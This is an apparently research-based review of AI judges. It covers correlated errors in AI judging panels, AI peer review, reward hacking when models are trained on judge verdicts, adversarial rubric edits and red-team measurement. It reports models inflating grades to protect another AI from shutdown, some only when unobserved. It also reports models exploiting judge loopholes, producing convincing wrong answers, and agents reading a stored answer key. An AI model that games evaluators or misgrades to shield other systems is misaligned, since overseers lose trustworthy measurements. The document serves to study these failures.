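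Marking against separate criteria also helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that judges using rubrics showed much less self-preference than judges comparing two answers directly, but about as much as judges giving a single overall score. Combining judges from several model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it. A mixed panel can cancel each family's preference for itself, but it will not remove a bias towards AI prose over human prose if all its members share that bias, as most of Laurito's models did.

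## Can AI judges check one another?

Adding more AI judges, as Arena does for its Alignment Index, helps correct for an unreliable one only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers (their false-positive rate). If they err independently, all three accept a given wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all accept the same wrong answers, the figure is still 20%. If each judge also rejects 10% of right answers, the rule for combining their verdicts matters too.

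| The panel accepts an answer if | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, identical errors | Right answers rejected, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts (no panel) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three accept | 10.4% | 20% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 0.8% | 20% | 27.1% |

Requiring all the judges to approve an answer screens out nearly all wrong answers when their errors are independent, but it also rejects over a quarter of the right ones. When the judges make the same errors, no rule for combining their verdicts is more accurate than a single judge.

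Judges can make the same mistakes without copying each other or having anything in common. Suppose one wrong answer in five is convincing, and each judge accepts 80% of the convincing wrong answers but only 5% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, and on any given answer the judges' mistakes are independent. Yet all three accept the same wrong answer about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times the 0.8% above. A majority vote accepts 18.5% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 20% a single judge accepts.

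### Why agreement proves little

A shared error is a mistake that several AI systems make together, so comparing their judgments doesn't reveal it. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions and human experts would accept 120 of those 200. Unless the reviewers err independently, the pattern of nominations alone is equally consistent with all 200 papers being good and with none of them being good.

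The overlap between the reviewers' nominations helps estimate how many good papers they missed among the other 800, which the experts' verdicts on the 200 can't show. Among the good papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first and second reviewers each nominated 36, including 6 that they both nominated. So the second reviewer found one in six of the first one's picks. If it finds one in six of all such papers, its 36 nominations imply a total of 216. The first two reviewers found 66 of these, which leaves 150 that no reviewer nominated.

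That estimate assumes that the reviewers choose papers independently. If they tend to like the same papers, the second reviewer finds a larger share of the good papers the first one picked than of the other good papers, and the panel has missed more than 150 good papers. It would then have found at most 44% of the good papers, even though most of its nominations were sound.

### How often models err together

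*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than that because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

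Models with the same architecture or provider made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and providers differed. Building a panel of AI judges from the best model at each of several companies therefore improves the individual judges but makes their remaining mistakes more alike.

Part of the overlap may reflect hard questions, as in the example of the convincing answers. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper co-credited to a bot, tested this on 27,842 questions that many models had answered. The median agreement between models, after allowing for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for question difficulty, the remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. A newer panel of ten models still had a small positive correlation after the adjustment.

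Zinner also found little connection between which models failed together and which companies made them, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding about providers. Both results are evidence against treating the number of companies represented on a panel as the number of independent opinions.

A panel of AI judges can let a wrong answer through because the judges share a flaw or because the question is hard for all of them, and the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one judge with another company's model may fix a flaw specific to one model family, but it won't help much with a question that is hard for every model.

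### Eight AI reviewers and a scientific paper

Scientific reviewing is a good test of AI panels because conferences keep records of several reviewers' opinions of the same paper. The results also matter to conference organizers. AAAI-26, for example, attached an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best.

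All eight AI models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Their combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with one another as the humans' were.

A standard formula shows how correlation can shrink a panel. If n judges are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

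n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.3, eight judges are worth 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Wei and colleagues' figure isn't quite the same quantity, since human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated, but the formula shows why a larger panel soon stops helping.

Letting the models confer didn't fix this. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. Some of that gap is expected, because the conferences had also based their decisions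 on the human reviews.

All these results use human reviewers as the standard, but human reviewers make mistakes. CMU's *Paper Reviewer* project checked individual points in reviews and judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewers' points correct, but only 79.1% of the lowest-rated reviewers' points. Three AI models scored between 81.9% and 86.2%, and their points were on average more significant than even the top-rated humans'. So some of the weaknesses the panel missed may not have been real, and Wei and colleagues' main measure of omissions does not credit the models for real problems that only they noticed.

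Still, the two projects found a similar gap. In the CMU data, AI reviewers' comments overlapped with one another far more than human reviewers' comments did. A panel of three models commented on most of the parts of a paper that human reviewers did, but made only about half of their specific criticisms.

### What panels find and what they miss

A panel of AI judges can catch many errors that a single judge would miss when its job is to find separate faults rather than agree on a score. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. A panel that reports everything any member notices also reports every member's mistaken complaints, so an author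 may have a long list to check.

For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a similar pattern outside science, in reviews of the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Comments about missing content made up 24.6% of human reviewers' comments but 5.4% of the AI reviewers'. The AI reviewers focused more on formatting, which made up 19.0% of their comments and 2.8% of the human reviewers'.

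The same study then gave three AI reviewers the changes that people had commented on, along with all the project's files. The AI reviewers reproduced 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the 1,912 human concerns, so together they covered at most 8.5%. The low figures partly reflect strict scoring, which required an AI reviewer to raise the same concern in the same direction. The figures are also far below the results for scientific papers, which suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

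People who read AI reviews often like them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of articles with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure King and Worthington could construct. One of the assessors was an AI judge, whose verdict alone would be suspect given what Laurito and colleagues found about AI judges and AI prose. But former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

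Other direct comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one study of 119 medical articles in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

This is all consistent with Wei and colleagues. An author may learn more from one AI review than from one human review, even if an editor who collects eight AI reviews learns little from the last five.

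### When AI reviewers disagree

AI models often rate the same papers differently, which one might not expect if they shared most of their errors. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, from 0 to 10. The table shows the systems' ratings when each paper carried a statement that its authors had used no AI.

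| Reviewer | Average rating | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

An author's chances would therefore depend mostly on which model did the reviewing. The models also ranked the papers differently, so a conference that used each model's rankings instead of its ratings would correct for strictness but not for this disagreement. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

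The models' disagreement is weak evidence that their errors are independent. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight judges are only as informative as about 2.6 independent ones, yet they can still disagree often. Averaging their judgments reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have added noise. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 position paper, found the opposite in reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, where AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different ones.

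AI judges agree much more closely when they have the answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested whether twelve AI reviewing systems could find them. A panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then compared each review with a list of the planted errors and decided which ones the reviewer had found. All three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts.

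The panel was also right most of the time, at least on the one paper that a person also marked. The person agreed with 127 of the panel's 132 verdicts, and the panel was too lenient in the other five. Verdicts were less reliable in another part of the study, which had no such list and required models to decide whether complaints about the unaltered papers were justified.

The reviewers had no answer key, and their results varied greatly. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. So models that agree when matching reviews against an answer key might disagree widely if they had to find the errors themselves.

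### Making a panel more independent

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

Changing the voting rule can help when judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of work at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accepted nearly everything but looked accurate because few of the answers were bad. Majority voting across several judges helped only slightly. Treating an answer as suspect if even a few judges objected worked much better. As in the first table, this rule will also reject more good answers, and it can't catch an error that no judge notices. A correction based on a small amount of human marking did better still, with half the maximum error of the best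 14-model panel.

Another approach is to give reviewers evidence that doesn't share their errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 on its own to the same model in Claude Code, which lets it run programs and open files. Given the same detailed instructions, the model found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers without the tools and 91.1% with them. Their system, Skepthical, has to open the papers that an article cites. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature better.

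Independence is also easy to lose when people join the panel. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that two human reviewers who read the same AI assessment may repeat its mistakes and examine the same parts of the submission. Giving the assessment to only one of them may leave the editor better informed, because the other can still find something the AI missed.

### Do AI judges protect other AI systems?

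The shared errors discussed so far are accidental. A panel would be even less useful if its members deliberately judged other AI systems too leniently, and one set of experiments suggests that they sometimes do.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the grading experiment, a fictional company called OpenBrain asks a model to score 20 answers from another AI agent. Under a written policy, the company shuts down any agent whose average score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose the answers so that honest scores would average below it. Nobody tells the model to protect the other agent.

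The researchers' follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the variations. One set of answers covers mathematics, facts and science, with a threshold of 80. A second contains creative word associations, and a third contains made-up "harmful" content, which is actually things associated with the colour red. Those two have thresholds of 80 and 90. In a related task, the model grades the other agent from A to C on its financial results, which show losses, and a C means shutdown.

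The model is also told how the two agents got on in earlier games unrelated to grading. Their trust score is 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Changing the relationship while keeping the answers the same can show whether the relationship affects the grade. The published rates of score inflation are differences from a baseline, so ordinary marking mistakes should not count as protection.

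Some models raised the failing scores to keep the other agent above the threshold. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes what the models wrote on a scratch pad that they had been told nobody would monitor. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. In some cases, a model inflated the scores only when it thought people weren't watching. The models also interfered with shutdowns in other ways, and the high rates in Kahn's article, such as 99.7%, are for those acts rather than for grading.

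One objection is that the scenario is artificial and the model may be playing a part. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns copied from training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know the cause but that the practical implications are the same regardless. That's right for a single inflated grade, but the cause still matters for predicting how often a judge will inflate grades in everyday use.

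The wording of the instructions could also be responsible. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models in earlier experiments schemed to save themselves largely because the instructions stressed how important their goal was. Song said her team's instructions did not do this. The follow-up paper adds further checks, including versions that use real company names instead of OpenBrain, use ordinary chats instead of the trust games, or remove a closing passage that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

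An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, retested the strongest results on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. As before, the models mostly protected good partners more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model.

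The replication then swapped the AI agent for a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. This makes loyalty to other AI systems an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to cause serious harm to anyone they have been told about, much as a teacher might hesitate to give the mark that gets a student expelled. An ordinary AI judge is given two answers and is not told what will happen to the loser, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by leaving the consequences out of the instructions.

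AI judges show little sign of favouring other AIs when no shutdown is at stake. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement in each paper about how its authors had used AI. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when told that AI had done all the work, and none changed its ratings significantly when told that AI had helped only with writing, code or research. Leysen and colleagues also cite a study of real peer reviews by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, in which reviews written with AI help seemed more favourable to papers written with AI help until the researchers accounted for paper quality.

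Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained language models to have different characters and had them score the same stories to test whether they favoured models like themselves. Judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. But a judge's character did change the scores it gave to identical stories, so a panel of judges with similar characters could share the same preferences even without favouring stories from similar models.

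## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an AI judge?

When a developer trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts, each round pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model to judge its own answers during training. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it to answer requests and grade answers on a few thousand examples based on human-written answers and rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of five three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one. The trained model then graded the answers in the next round.

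The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading of answers also came closer to human rankings. But it didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the training mainly helped it use its existing knowledge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a simpler version, in which the reward is the probability the model gives to its own answer. This makes already probable answers more probable, without any new evidence that they are right.

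### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how long a developer can keep training on an imperfect reward. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They called its scores the gold reward, trained smaller reward models to predict them, and then optimized language models against these smaller models.

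The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. They fitted two curves, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-n sampling, which skips training and simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold reward to 0.66.

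Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helped only in the way that stopping early would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization (the method Yuan used) when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), however, the earlier work didn't establish how the safe amount of training grows with the amount of preference data. Developers therefore have to watch for the peak, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

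### A model that marks its own arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, could measure correctness independently of the judge, because the final answer to a school arithmetic problem is either right or wrong. In the main experiment, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and graded them without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model to prefer the accepted ones, and repeated this once. Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against an answer key that was not used in training.

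Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's extended reasoning and requiring terse answers. On average over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that were accepted after training were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

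A control run used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that this brief training couldn't teach the model much arithmetic under any reward.

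### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap follows from two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts the right answers it doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that get past it:

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

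Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Zhou's figures for the 4-billion-parameter model fit this well:

| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gap by the formula | Gap measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | 0.651 | 0.036 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| After training | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.716 | 0.735 |

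The second row is slightly off because its error rates come from the mildest of the three runs, while its accuracy and measured gap are averages over all three.

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy for any judge. The experiments show how close to this limit training can push a model.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
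|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

When the model was allowed to reason step by step, it was usually right, which left little room for a gap. Despite the small gap, the judge was unreliable on the remaining mistakes and accepted more than half of the wrong answers. On the factual questions, the judge was slightly too strict and did not inflate the scores.

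### Other judges accept the same mistakes

The model learned only from its own verdicts, so a different judge might have caught its errors. Zhou had other models judge the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
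| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The 55% comes from the mildest run, and the average over three runs was 65%. If the three judges erred independently, they would all accept 47% of the wrong answers in that run (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Shared errors, which weaken panels generally, account for the other 8 points. Most of the failure comes from each judge accepting too many wrong answers on its own.

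Training with the three-judge panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. The model's accuracy didn't change. It had learned to produce mistakes that convince AI judges in general.

### A judge that answers first

The judge already had instructions to solve each problem independently. When Zhou made them firmer and added an instruction to reject an answer when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. Under this rule the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time.

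A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that, so the judge can't have been working independently, whatever its instructions said, and the answer it was shown was influencing its verdict.

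Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after the self-play training, and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used it as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The remedy prevented the inflation, but the model's arithmetic accuracy again stayed flat.

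Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, saw a milder version of the same effect in a judge that rated code quality. The judge's exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6% after four rounds of rewriting the rubric. Asking for the explanation before the score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%.

### Where the remedy runs out

In Zhou's experiment, the same model answered about 21% of the arithmetic problems correctly in the terse format required of the writer and 93% when it worked them out as the judge. A developer who wanted better arithmetic could therefore have just let the writer reason. Tasks that a model often fails even when it does its best are more worrying, because the judge may not be able to solve them either.

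Zhou's coding test comes closer to that case. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked one. When the model judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' real pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with all 16, but the selected programs were hardly more likely to work. Making the judge commit to its own solution before judging cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

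Training also does not always lead a model to exploit its judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the arithmetic experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B was a stricter judge of its own work to begin with, and its inflation was weaker. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence of how often this happens in the largest systems.

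The remedy also needs a final answer that a judge can match exactly, which conversation doesn't have. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next. A judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored how closely the meaning matched and how much of the real reply's information the prediction included. The scores rose throughout training. Two annotators then chose between real and generated replies without knowing which was which.

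| Training | How often annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.5% |
| AI judge's reward, with or without reasoning | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | 47.25% |
| Imitating real replies, with reasoning | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models wrote long replies full of needless affirmations and side details. Such replies can cover everything in the reference reply, but people don't talk like that. A reference answer therefore helps only if the comparison measures what matters about it. Training worked when it used the same human replies without a judge and rewarded the model for making the person's actual words more probable.

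### Which weaknesses get exploited

Some judges mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, even when they have the right answer to compare it with. Yet a model trained against such a judge may never exploit the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. They call the product of the two rates exposure:

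exposure = how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once, so the first trick should spread sooner even though it fools the judge less reliably.

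Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one the model produced most often in only two. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted "{" on only 13% of problems and was exploited in one of three runs.

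The advantage formula used in this kind of training helps explain why exploitation happened only on hard problems. In these runs, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.6 if the judge accepts two answers out of eight, but only about +0.5 if it accepts six. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick much more strongly when most honest attempts fail, which fits Zhou's finding that inflation is worst where accuracy is low.

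The model produced these tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data. Control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The formula is therefore better evidence about which known trick will spread than about whether a model will invent one. It also predicts only the first trick to spread, since another that the judge accepts more often can take over later.

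Patching a judge one flaw at a time did little to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule blocking one trick, and the model exploited another trick every time. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had originally won out, blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

### Changing the rubric

Rewording a judge's rubric can also change what a model learns, and the usual checks may not reveal it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for rubrics that preserved a judge's agreement with human preferences on a benchmark but lowered it on another set of comparisons. To mislead the model that rewrote the rubrics, they relabelled some of the judge's correct verdicts as errors for it to fix.

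| | Original rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, benchmark | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Helpfulness, other comparisons | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness, benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Harmlessness, other comparisons | 82.6% | 54.7% |

A developer looking only at the benchmark would have approved both edits. Reading the rubrics might not have helped, because human reviewers in a blind comparison tended to prefer the edited versions. One edited rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest response, even to harmless questions.

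Editing the rubric also changed the models trained on its verdicts. Ding and colleagues trained one model on the original rubric's verdicts and another on the edited rubric's, then had a separate AI judge compare their answers. The model trained with the edited rubric won about 40% of comparisons on helpfulness and 42% on harmlessness. It lost more often than it won even on the kind of request the benchmark covers, where the edited rubric had passed its check. An edited rubric can get as many benchmark comparisons right as the original while favouring different answers among those the model writes in training.

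These edits came from a search for the worst acceptable rubric, so they show what an attacker could do rather than what usually happens. When the search was only for a higher benchmark score, accuracy on the other comparisons changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points across four pairs of datasets. Defences against deliberate edits worked better for helpfulness than for harmlessness. For helpfulness, a majority vote of three judges cut the 9.5-point loss to 5.8, and checking the rubric on a second benchmark cut it to 4.3. For harmlessness, the vote cut the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7, and the second benchmark made no difference.

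### Cases from working pipelines

Developers have run into the same problem while building real systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that predicts what a computer would show after an action, such as the output of a command. An AI judge scored the predictions on five criteria. The model learned to add phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate.

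The team had the judge require an exact match wherever the output was predictable, so self-praise there earned nothing. It also showed the judge only the prediction, not the reasoning behind it, and added a reward from programs that check some outputs, with the judge's score weighted nine times as heavily as the programs' results. Training then ran stably, though the team gives no figures for how common self-praise was before or after.

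In Wahi's pipelines, which review contracts and code, the models' weights stay fixed and an AI optimizer rewrites their instructions to raise a judge's score. One rewrite wrapped every explanation in set phrases containing keywords the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

Tuning the judge itself had a similar weakness. One judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 folders of code used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the 39 not used for tuning. Engineers had scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to match the engineers had scored the rest, so the drop doesn't measure agreement with people alone.

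Some failures were unrelated to the judge's preferences. On a contract test, agents that found a stored answer key scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access to it. Wahi noticed because the agents had passed a faulty question whose expected answer no honest analysis could have produced. Wahi now includes such questions deliberately, treats a perfect score as a warning sign, and lets mechanical checks overrule the AI judge. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each figure comes from a single run, so the failures themselves are more informative than the exact percentages.

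### Penalties that change during training

If a model keeps finding new ways to please a judge, a developer can try to update the reward as it does so. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on counselling conversations and short stories, using reward models trained on human preferences. Every five training steps, a second AI model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A third model checks every answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

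reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty is removed from the list once the model stops triggering it. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit matters much in one answer, but both show how narrow the model's writing had become.

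The reward model's score rose steadily without penalties, while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell, much as Gao's curves would suggest.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, though they didn't remove it. Stopping early when training on the reward model alone would have avoided most of the decline, but it wouldn't have reached the higher peak.

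Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs that showed the counselling model's bad habits. The retrained version was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test comparisons. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the habits that appeared this time were mostly different.

The penalties can only target a habit that has already begun to spread and that the second model flags as a problem. That model can easily spot a repeated opening word in a sample of 32 answers, but it would struggle to spot a convincing arithmetic mistake of the kind Zhou found unless it worked out the answer itself. The researchers measured quality with benchmarks rather than with patients or readers, so it isn't yet clear how much of the improvement people would notice.

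## What does automated red teaming measure?

An AI judge's mistakes matter even when nobody trains on its verdicts, because developers also use them to decide whether a model is safe. In automated red teaming, an attacker model tries to get a target model to behave harmfully, and a grader, usually a third model, judges whether the attack succeeded. The attacker can then try again, using the target's answer and sometimes the grader's score.

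The usual summary is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests with at least one answer graded as a success ÷ requests tested

Attack success rate counts the requests on which an attack succeeds at least once, so extra attempts at the same request can only raise it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 60% of the time in 90 attempts and 98% of the time in 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one.

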